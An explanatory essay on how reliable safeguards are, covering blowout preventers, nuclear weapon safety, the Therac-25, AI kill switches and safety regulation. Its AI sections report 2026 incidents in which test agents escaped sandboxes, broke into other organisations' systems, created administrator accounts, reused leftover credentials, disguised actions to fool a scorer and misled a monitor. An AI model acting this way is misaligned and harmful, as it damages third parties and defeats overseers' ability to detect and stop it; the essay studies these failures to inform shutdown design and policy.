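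A working ram would probably not have saved the 11 people, because the gas was already above it. It might have kept the rig from sinking and would have prevented most of the spill. *Loss of Well Control Occurrence and Size Estimators, Phase I and II* (Holand, 2017) puts the spill at 4.25 million barrels. A device that depends on a person to recognise the emergency can be no more reliable than that person. In the drilling accidents Holand studied, crews noticed about half of the kicks with known timing late.

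### Availability and success

Engineers have often put the reliability of blowout preventers at about 99%. American Bureau of Shipping and ABSG Consulting's *Blowout Preventer (BOP) Maintenance and Inspection Study Final Report* (2013) drew on more than 430 failures from 23 rigs in the Gulf of Mexico and calculated that preventers were available for 98.7% to 99.0% of the time they spent on a well. The figure rises to 99.9% if a preventer counts as failed only when every redundant part is out of action, and falls to about 98.4% if every underwater repair is assumed to require hauling the preventer to the surface.

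Availability is a share of time, and a preventer in perfect working order may still be unable to cut the pipe in front of it. If u is the share of time for which the device is out of action, and q is the chance that a working device can't cope with the emergency, then

PFD = u + (1 − u)q.

The 99% figures measure only u. Evidence about q comes from tests that West Engineering Services, a consultancy, reviewed for the offshore regulator in 2002. Of seven rams that rig operators had tested on the pipe they planned to use, five succeeded in the workshop. After the engineers allowed for the pressure at depth, which pushes back against the pistons, only three of six passed.

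With u at 1% and q at 50%, the PFD is 50.5%. Cutting the preventer's downtime to a tenth, so that u is 0.1%, would lower the PFD only to 50.05%. With only six tests, a 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 12% to 88%, but even at 12%, q would add far more to the PFD than the 1% of the time the preventer is out of action. These figures apply to emergencies in which cutting the pipe is the last resort, since the seals around the pipe can stop a kick without any cutting.

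According to the National Academies, the risk-management firm Det Norske Veritas calculated from hours of downtime that blowout preventers were 99% reliable, but in the same study predicted that a preventer with two blind shear rams had an almost 70% chance of sealing a well.

### The record in real blowouts

Holand found that the blowout preventer failed to close in 50% of surface blowouts from floating drilling rigs between 2000 and 2015, which the totals imply was two out of four. In the rest, the rock or the cement around the well gave way. Holand did the study for the US offshore regulator, which had not formally endorsed it. On rigs fixed to the seabed, the crew had already removed the preventer in about two blowouts out of nine.

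Even a longer list of blowouts could not show how often preventers work, because it would leave out the kicks they stopped. Measuring their reliability requires a count of all the kicks that crews tried to stop with a preventer. Collecting this data is possible, since one study cited by the National Academies recorded 48 kicks in 83 wells drilled in 1997 and 1998.

The same problem affects a widely repeated count from Det Norske Veritas, in which preventers secured the well in 6 of 11 blowouts. Midé Technology Corporation rechecked the database for its *Deep Water Drilling Risk Reduction Assessment* (2010) and found ten incidents, five of which it marked as cases where the preventer had not failed. The preventer closed the well in only one of those five, according to the descriptions. In two the crew did not use it, in another it had apparently been off the well, and in the last the crew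 diverted the flow. The original count, which Midé still used in its own analysis, is not a success rate for preventers that someone tried to close.

### Why tests can overstate reliability

Test conditions are usually milder than those in an emergency. Technicians test shear rams at the surface, on taut pipe, with no oil or gas rushing past. They test portable generators for an hour, although a plant may need them for days. Testing more often would find hidden faults sooner, but it would not show whether the equipment works in conditions that the tests leave out.

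An emergency can also damage the safeguard, which violates the usual assumption that a device's condition is unrelated to when it is needed. At Macondo, the explosion that made it urgent to close the ram also cut the cables used to trigger it.

Some tests check only part of what a fail-safe must do. When the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer received a command from the crew, it returned a signal confirming receipt, but no sensor confirmed that the blades had moved, cut the pipe or stopped the flow. The National Academies recommended that regulators require impartial tests under the most demanding conditions an emergency could produce.

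### Goldsboro and the safety of nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon is safe as long as it does nothing, so it suits fail-safe design much better than a generator does. Early American weapons had a simple interlock. Crews kept the nuclear material outside the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. According to *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, designers began sealing the material inside in the late 1950s so that weapons would be ready sooner. They then relied on switches to keep electricity away from the detonators.

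On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two nuclear bombs fell. One bomb landed by parachute with little damage. The breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth was a switch still set to "safe". Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, called it a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". On other flights, shorted wires or human error had turned the same kind of switch on.

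Some weapons of the period had sensors that armed them only when they detected the acceleration or air pressure of a real drop. But a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one that a crew releases on purpose. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, gives this as a main lesson of Goldsboro. These sensors can therefore work as designed and still fail to prevent a disaster.

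### The Walske criteria

In 1968, Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set the limits that American weapons still have to meet. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for use, the chance that faulty components set off a nuclear explosion must not exceed:

- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
- one in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire.

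The second limit applies once an accident has happened, so the military can't meet it by arguing that crashes are rare. As a PFD, it is ten times stricter than the strictest figure on the SIL scale. Earlier targets combined the chance of an accident with the chance of an explosion after one. One Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept accidental explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and put the acceptable chance of one at 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs.

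The accident record is far too short to confirm the million-to-one figure. Donnell counts 32 accidents in which a weapon's conventional explosive detonated or burned, or radioactive material escaped. None caused a nuclear explosion, but even if each had carried a 1% chance of causing one, there would still have been a 72% chance that none did. Some of the early accidents involved bombs without their nuclear material, which makes the record weaker evidence about sealed weapons.

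### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia's engineers therefore tried to design weapons whose behaviour in an accident they could predict without knowing exactly what the accident would be. Their approach rests on three principles.

Isolation means surrounding the parts needed for a nuclear explosion with barriers that keep out electricity and other energy. The weapon still has to work when a president orders its use, so the barriers must have an opening. A switch called a strong link blocks that opening.

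Incompatibility means that the strong link opens only for a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Older switches responded to a 28-volt supply, which a loose wire in the aircraft could provide. A strong link needs a specific complex pattern, which the weapon does not store. If the strong link receives a wrong pattern, it locks permanently in the safe position.

No barrier can survive every fire, so the third principle, inoperability, requires the weapon to become inoperable before its barriers fail. Designers build an essential part, the weak link, from a material that melts or breaks down at a lower temperature than the barriers and strong links can withstand. In a fire, the weak link should fail first, leaving the weapon unable to produce a nuclear explosion.

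Weaver says testing often cannot show that a single device fails only once in a million times. Designers instead reach that figure by combining two independent subsystems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents, although independence is harder to ensure in more complex weapons.

The case for the one-in-a-million figure therefore rests on physics and design, with tests in support. The case is stronger because a melting point is easier to predict than the path of a stray current through a burning aircraft, but engineers have been wrong before about how components behave in fires. In the 1950s they assumed that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and that short circuits would disable a weapon. When Sandia tested those assumptions in the late 1960s, it found that circuit boards and wiring behaved unpredictably in fires and that some short circuits could make matters worse. Weaver and Donnell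 both worked at the laboratory that designs these systems, though both acknowledge its past mistakes. The improvements also reached the weapons slowly, and by 1990 only half of the stockpile had them.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, Sandia routinely tests about 13 weapons of each type a year. This gives at least a 90% chance of finding, within two years, any defect that affects a tenth of the weapons. By the same calculation, a defect in one weapon in a hundred would have only a 23% chance of being found among the 26 weapons tested.

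Extra safety devices can also stop a weapon from working when the military wants it to, and in the late 1950s the Army resisted one new switch for that reason. The requirements now strongly favour safety. Designers often have to show only that a weapon will work at least 90% of the time, so they can accept a one-in-ten chance of a dud to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental explosion. Few other safeguards are allowed to interfere with normal operation so often. A driller, for example, could not use a blowout preventer that closed by mistake one time in ten.

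### Software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation-therapy machine, relied on software for protection that hardware had provided in earlier models. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died from their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. Without the target, the strong beam could kill. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but on the Therac-25 the manufacturer relied on the computer instead.

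In two accidents in Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets. The software missed part of the correction, which left the beam and the turntable in mismatched settings. In a later accident in Washington State, a counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip its check of the turntable. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could start the beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

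The manufacturer's safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number or including programming errors. After an early accident, the manufacturer blamed a switch that it could not show to be faulty, replaced it, and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but more overdoses followed.

The Therac-20's software contained the same error that caused the Texas accidents. When students at one hospital entered settings carelessly, the machine blew fuses because its hardware blocked the dangerous combination. Nobody was hurt, so for years users had treated the blown fuses as a nuisance. The hardware interlocks protected patients but also hid the fault, which made the old software look safe enough to use without them. The manufacturer eventually repaired the Therac-25, adding, among other changes,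 a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

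## Emergency shutdown of AI systems

The Therac-25 had one beam, so a circuit that cut the beam protected the patient. An AI model, by contrast, can run as thousands of copies on computers owned by several companies, and no single switch can stop them all. The term "AI kill switch" covers many ways to stop an AI system quickly or cut off whatever it is using to cause harm. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, places these switches at several levels, from the hardware that runs a model to the software through which it acts. The owner of each level is technically able to carry out a shutdown but may not be the company that developed the model.

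### Where a switch could act

| Level | Who holds the control | What it stops | What else it disrupts | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The chip's operator, or whoever issues its permission to run | Everything running on that chip | Other work that shares the chip | See whether the chip still computes |
| Data centre power | The data centre's operator | Every machine in the building | All other customers there | Read the power meters |
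| Network | The data centre or an internet provider | Traffic in and out, though the model may keep running | Other services on the same connection | Try to connect from outside |
| Cloud account | The cloud company or its customer | All the machines that customer rents | The customer's unrelated services | List the machines still running |
| Model access | Usually the developer | Requests to the developer's own service | Every product built on the model | Send a test request |
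| Agent software | The company running the agent | The agent's ability to take actions | Half-finished tasks | Look for programs and accounts the agent left behind |

A check at one level can't show that no copy is running somewhere else.

Most levels allow both narrow and broad action. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can shut off one chip or the whole building. Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive action that will halt the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block that customer. If an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, stopping it may take several broad actions and the cooperation of several companies.

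The simplest switches already exist. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. He thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents so far, but describes shutting down AI on a global scale as almost impossible.

A more ambitious idea is to build the switch into the chips. Mark Nitzberg, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggests that each data-centre chip could require a new message from the authorities every minute and stop if none arrives. This design is fail-safe because a broken connection stops the chip, but like other fail-safes it can cause unnecessary shutdowns. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need 144 million messages a day. If one in ten million went missing, about 14 chips would stop unnecessarily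 each day. A grace period would prevent most of these stops, but it would also let a dangerous system run for longer.

### Containment failures in 2026

AI companies test dangerous abilities in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can affect. A model that stays in its sandbox is easy to find and stop. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

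OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it assumed that the agents could not reach the internet or one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were mostly looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed were ones that none of its models had ever solved.

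The agents had no barrier between them because they all installed software through one internal service, which METR notes did not keep its users' activity separate. The service could also reach the internet, and agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach it themselves. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests.

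Hugging Face discovered the break-in first, cut off access on 13 July and announced the incident three days later. OpenAI's security software raised an alert on 19 July about activity inside the company's own network, but staff did not connect it to Hugging Face until the next day. The attack had ended before OpenAI's shutdown, because Hugging Face had cut off access and many agents' runs had ended on 12 July for unexplained reasons.

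The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this too, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner had checked every connection beforehand or watched the logs in real time. Anthropic found the incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

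That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

Six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, led to the first three incidents. This is not a failure rate for the barrier, because there was no barrier where the connection was open, and Anthropic did not report how many models in properly sealed environments tried to get out and failed.

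Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but by September it had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One model had stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real, but this may have been luck, because the model usually continued when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run.

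The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had intentionally given the model internet access, so this failure did not involve a missing network barrier.

### From alarm to shutdown

Stopping a dangerous AI system requires detecting the problem, locating every part of the system, authorising the shutdown, carrying it out and verifying that it worked. OpenAI's technical report shows how long this took in practice.

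Software can detect a problem within seconds, but a person still has to recognise that an alert is serious. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not know what this meant. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, 22 days before the alert that led to the shutdown.

Responders have to find the machines and accounts involved and identify who controls them. The agents had worked through Hugging Face, an application run by another company's customer, and a storage account at a third organisation. OpenAI could search its own network, but it needed other companies to tell it what had happened on theirs.

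**Authorise.** After the June alert, responders traced the activity to a test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the overloaded software service failed, OpenAI took it offline and removed the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests two days later, and agents had a new message board by 8 July. Nitzberg points out that people may have to decide before they have all the facts. Vermeer adds that a company loses money and competitive position when it shuts down a system, which discourages it from using a switch even if it has one.

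After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the main model responsible.

Reports that a system has been shut down need to be verified. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found another version still running.

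A model's developer can often shut it down alone if every copy runs on the developer's own service. If an agent has reached other companies' systems, the developer also depends on those companies to find it, shut it down and verify that it has stopped. People have to authorise the shutdown unless a company has agreed in advance to let software act without approval.

The agents needed much less time, going from first running their own commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty now leads to a pause, whereas in June it let the test continue. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems, which would remove the delay but make false alarms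 more disruptive.

### Comparison with an industrial shutdown system

Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants. Those systems have a known safe state (such as a closed fuel valve) and a defined trigger (such as a pressure limit), and they undergo regular tests. An AI shutdown can copy parts of this design, but each part is harder to achieve.

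Shutting down an AI model may be unsafe for the people who depend on it. *The AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill before the US Congress, would address this by having officials consider moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Cutting off access can also have wide effects. According to an article in Lawfare, a US government order made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, including at institutions in allied countries. The government later reversed the order.

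Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. Unlike closing a fuel valve, it may not end the activity, because the agent may have changed other systems in ways that let the next one continue. In OpenAI's case, agents running a different model found credentials that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used them to regain administrator access.

The trigger is harder to define because no gauge measures whether an AI system is out of control. The system can also influence the evidence. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reviews models' reasoning after a run, would have missed the company's most serious incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation and concluded that no real harm was occurring. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained actions that agents had disguised. The examples METR saw were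 small tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that the disguises were meant to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. But the ability to disguise actions would make a real shutdown harder to trigger and verify.

Shutdown is harder when a system has many copies, because the small chances of missing each one add up, just as small risks do across many plants. If a shutdown has to reach 1,200 copies, roughly the number of agents on the message board, and has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each, there is a 70% chance that at least one keeps running. Reducing this to 1% would require cutting the chance of missing each copy to about 1 in 120,000. This calculation is too pessimistic if all the copies run on one service, because a single command can stop them together. It is more relevant when copies are spread across many owners, and it is too optimistic if nobody knows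 that some of them exist. Once people have downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, its developer can't stop those copies by closing its own service.

Unlike a relief valve, an AI system might also act to avoid a test or a shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The 2026 incidents provide little evidence either way, because the agents were trying to complete or cheat on tests, not to keep themselves running.

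### No measured failure rate

Nobody appears to have published a measured failure rate for an AI kill switch at any level. The closest evidence concerns detection and comes from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that one set of its safety filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and another set would have blocked two of them.

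Detecting three out of three incidents is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a system that misses up to 63% of such incidents. Both companies ran these checks after they knew what had happened, and OpenAI used that knowledge to improve its monitors. On 27 June, staff saw an alert and let the test continue, so even a perfect detector would not have stopped it.

A company could measure more of the shutdown sequence with drills. One team could start harmless copies of a model in places unknown to the response team, including on a partner's machines, and then order a shutdown without warning. The company would record how long each step took and how many copies survived. Drills would reveal missing contact details, forgotten accounts and staff who lack the authority to act. They would be much less informative about a system that was trying to avoid shutdown, since the harmless copies would not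 try to. A full drill would also interrupt paying customers, so companies would probably test one part at a time.

### Proposals in the United States and Britain

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts.

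After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls. Qualifying incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and loss of control. The company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime or pay up to $20 million a day. It would have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify this by inspection or other means.

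The bill therefore covers authorisation and verification, two steps that went wrong at OpenAI. But it sets no schedule for testing the switch before an emergency. The department could add one through its rules. Without regular tests, a broken switch could go unnoticed until the first shutdown order.

In August, Lieu argued that Congress should pass the bill this year because advanced models were already breaking into other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). However, the bill may not cover the 2026 break-ins, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and they all began in tests. Officials could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer part of a test. The bill may also not cover the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which was for internal research only, because it applies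 to systems that companies offer to outsiders. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, which may explain this gap.

A House bill was still in committee in mid-September. Feldgoise and colleagues also point to a Senate bill, S. 5417, and another House bill from Representative Kean. Some of the proposals would let government officials order a shutdown.

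California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026. According to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026), it revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch. The order does not yet require companies to build one. Five days later, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers. The state is considering whether to require an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models and to place independent assessors inside the companies that develop them.

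Supporters see a kill switch as a last line of defence, and local versions are cheap. Moran has argued that AI should keep advancing as long as people "keep the capability to control the technology we build". The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), however, objected that switches in chips would raise costs for American chipmakers and make foreign customers fear that Washington could shut down their computers. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warned that such switches would also attract hackers. The House bill avoids the extra cost of special chips because companies could comply by controlling access to their own services. However, the order against Anthropic's foreign users shows that the worry about government power would remain.

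*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The quotation in the title continues "created in the US", which suggests the objection that a British switch would not control American systems. Britain could still cut off British users' access to a model or order a British data centre to stop running it, but it would need help from the company or the US government to stop the same model in an American data centre.

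## How reliably regulation prevents accidents

A law that makes AI companies build a kill switch does little good unless someone checks that the switch works and has the power to make the company repair it. Regulators influence how often dangerous situations arise and how well other people's safeguards cope with them, but they rarely stop an accident in progress, so their own reliability is hard to measure. In the best-studied case, workplace safety in the United States, an inspection seems to prevent 4% to 9% of serious injuries at the inspected workplace over the next few years.

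### The regulatory cycle

Most safety regulation follows a cycle of six steps. For chemical plants whose pressurised vessels rely on relief valves, it might look like this:

| Step | What the regulator does | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Set a standard | Requires a test of every relief valve once a year | The rule overlooks a hazard or allows too long between tests |
| License | Approves the plant's design before it opens | The regulator misunderstands the design and approves a valve that is too small |
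| Inspect | Visits the plant to check valves and test records | Nobody visits, or the inspector misses a rusted valve |
| Enforce | Orders repairs, fines the owner or closes the plant | The owner finds it cheaper to pay the fine |
| Collect incident reports | Requires plants to report stuck valves | The plant keeps quiet, or nobody who reads the report understands it |
| Revise | Changes the standard when the reports show a problem | The rule stays the same until a vessel bursts |

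A bad safety standard endangers every plant it covers, whereas an inspector who misses a rusted valve endangers only one. Careful inspection does not help when the standard is bad, because the plants all meet it.

No single probability of failure on demand (PFD) can describe all this. A pressure surge is a demand on the relief valve, but not on the inspector who visited last spring. What the regulator changes is the yearly rate of demands, D, and the PFD of the plant's own safeguards, P. The share of accidents that remains under regulation is

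(D with regulation × P with regulation) ÷ (D without × P without).

Suppose that without regulation, plants would test their valves once in ten years. For a valve with one dangerous hidden failure per million hours, yearly testing cuts the probability of failure on demand (PFD) from about 0.04 to 0.0044. A rule requiring yearly tests would therefore prevent about 90% of bursts if every plant obeyed it, but only about 45% if half the plants ignored it.

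Nobody can observe how many accidents regulated plants would have had without a regulator. Comparing inspected plants with uninspected ones does not solve this problem, because inspectors tend to visit the most dangerous plants, which can make inspections look harmful.

### Randomly assigned inspections

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which let researchers avoid this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates at inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and injury costs fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or closed more often.

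The study is not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the inspection draw and had to build a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. The US Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate" in a review with the same title as the study.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) provided a better test by randomly choosing which workplaces to inspect from a list of those with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funded the research, reports results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over the inspection year and the following three, though this just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, which implies a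 reduction of 4%, or 0.8 serious injuries, per inspection.

The same researchers reported a higher estimate in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), finding that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. The gap may come partly from the longer period and partly from the comparison group behind the lower estimate of 3%, since OSHA ended up inspecting 24% of the workplaces that had not been chosen. Dividing the 3% by the 56-percentage-point difference in inspection rates between the two groups gives about 5%, though this is rough because many of the extra inspections came late.

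Other studies disagree more sharply:

- Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's list. An inspection prevented about 1.6 serious cases a year per 100 full-time workers, with the clearest effect in manufacturing.
- McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of regulatory workplace safety inspections on workers' compensation claim rates*, found no general benefit in Alberta, Canada. Claims fell by 28% at transport firms in the second year after more than one inspection, but rose by 12% at construction firms in the first year. An inspection may prompt workers to report injuries they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

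Evidence reviews differ on how well penalties work. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools…* (2013) called the effect of fines uncertain and the quality of the evidence low to very low. The Institute for Work & Health's *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015) reported strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they end in a citation or penalty, and found that the mere chance of an inspection was less effective.

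If the chance of an inspection does little to prevent injuries, the number of inspections limits how many injuries they can prevent. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). If each inspection prevents 9% of injuries for five years, at most 5% of workplaces benefit at any time, and inspections directly prevent less than half a percent of injuries nationwide. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because OSHA targets dangerous workplaces. But OSHA made 20% fewer inspections over six months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Sullivan and O'Brien's *Workplace Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025* (2026).

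These results may not apply to disasters. Researchers can measure a 9% change in injuries because injuries are common, but a reactor or oil rig may run for decades without a major accident. An employer can also prevent many falls and cuts while neglecting equipment that prevents disasters, such as relief valves.

### The accident record in aviation

Commercial aviation has become safer by far more than any of these inspection studies would suggest. Passengers' risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly halving every decade, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024). IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

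Arnold Barnett, the MIT professor behind the long-run figures, suggests several causes of this improvement, including collision-avoidance systems, better training and the work of bodies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The study did not test these explanations, so it does not show how much regulators contributed. The explanations also overlap, since regulators have made some safety equipment compulsory.

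Differences between countries suggest that air safety depends on more than aircraft technology. Barnett sorted countries into three groups by safety record, and the worst had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the best, although airlines around the world fly many of the same models. But the groups also differ in wealth, airports and airlines, and a country's death rate can reflect another country's regulation. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft flown by Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Those deaths count against the worst group, but an American regulator had certified the aircraft. Both crashes also fall within the safest period in the series, which shows that a steadily improving average can hide a serious regulatory failure.

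Aviation's system for learning from accidents has gaps too. IATA found that countries had completed the required reports for only 63% of investigations from 2019 to 2023. Africa had the lowest completion rate, 19%, and the highest accident rate. But the former Soviet countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States had the highest completion rate, 81%, and the second-highest accident rate, so completing reports is not enough to keep accident rates low.

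### Counting near-accidents at reactors

Severe reactor accidents are too rare to give a useful yearly rate, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts near-accidents, which it calls precursors. When a plant reports an event, such as a failed generator, NRC analysts calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong. They generally count the event as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by at least one in a million.

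According to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts set aside 141 after a first look, studied the other 24 and classed nine of those as precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection at the Waterford plant, where an emergency generator had failed a 24-hour test. The operator had issued no such report, so a regulator that relied only on operators' reports would have missed it.

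The NRC found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began, and no significant trend within the decade. Hunter takes the lack of an increase as a sign that the agency's oversight remains effective, but the data don't support that conclusion. Even if 37 precursors had occurred in each half of the decade, the data would be compatible with a rise of nearly 60% in the underlying rate. A flat rate also doesn't show what would have happened with weaker oversight.

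The number of precursors is a poor measure of total risk, because two of the 74 events, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the estimated risk. The count is mainly useful for identifying problems to investigate. Emergency generators, for example, were involved in 16 precursors in the latest three years, which equals the highest three-year total on record. The NRC can address such problems before they contribute to an accident.

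### How the FAA came to certify the 737 MAX

The FAA relies on manufacturers to do much of its certification work. Boeing employees in a special unit check designs and issue approvals on the agency's behalf. They know the aircraft better than most government engineers could, but Boeing pays them. Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max* describes charts from a government review that show Boeing's share of the certification plans for the MAX growing from a third to nearly 90% in about three years.

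Boeing wanted a more efficient 737 quickly, and the larger engines it chose had to sit further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep, nose-high manoeuvres, this made the nose tend to rise further, and the controls did not feel as smooth as FAA rules required. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down automatically. The original version relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

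The certification standard was partly to blame. The FAA certified the MAX as an amendment to the 737 design, which dated from 1967. Its guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old models, according to a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. This left room for argument about what counted as new. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that in 2013 Boeing deliberately avoided defining MCAS as a new function because doing so would have raised costs and led to more scrutiny and pilot training.

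The licensing step then failed because the FAA did not understand what it was approving. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) reported that Boeing had mentioned MCAS at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it. Boeing later gave the system much more power to lower the nose and did not submit the documents describing the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers had approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

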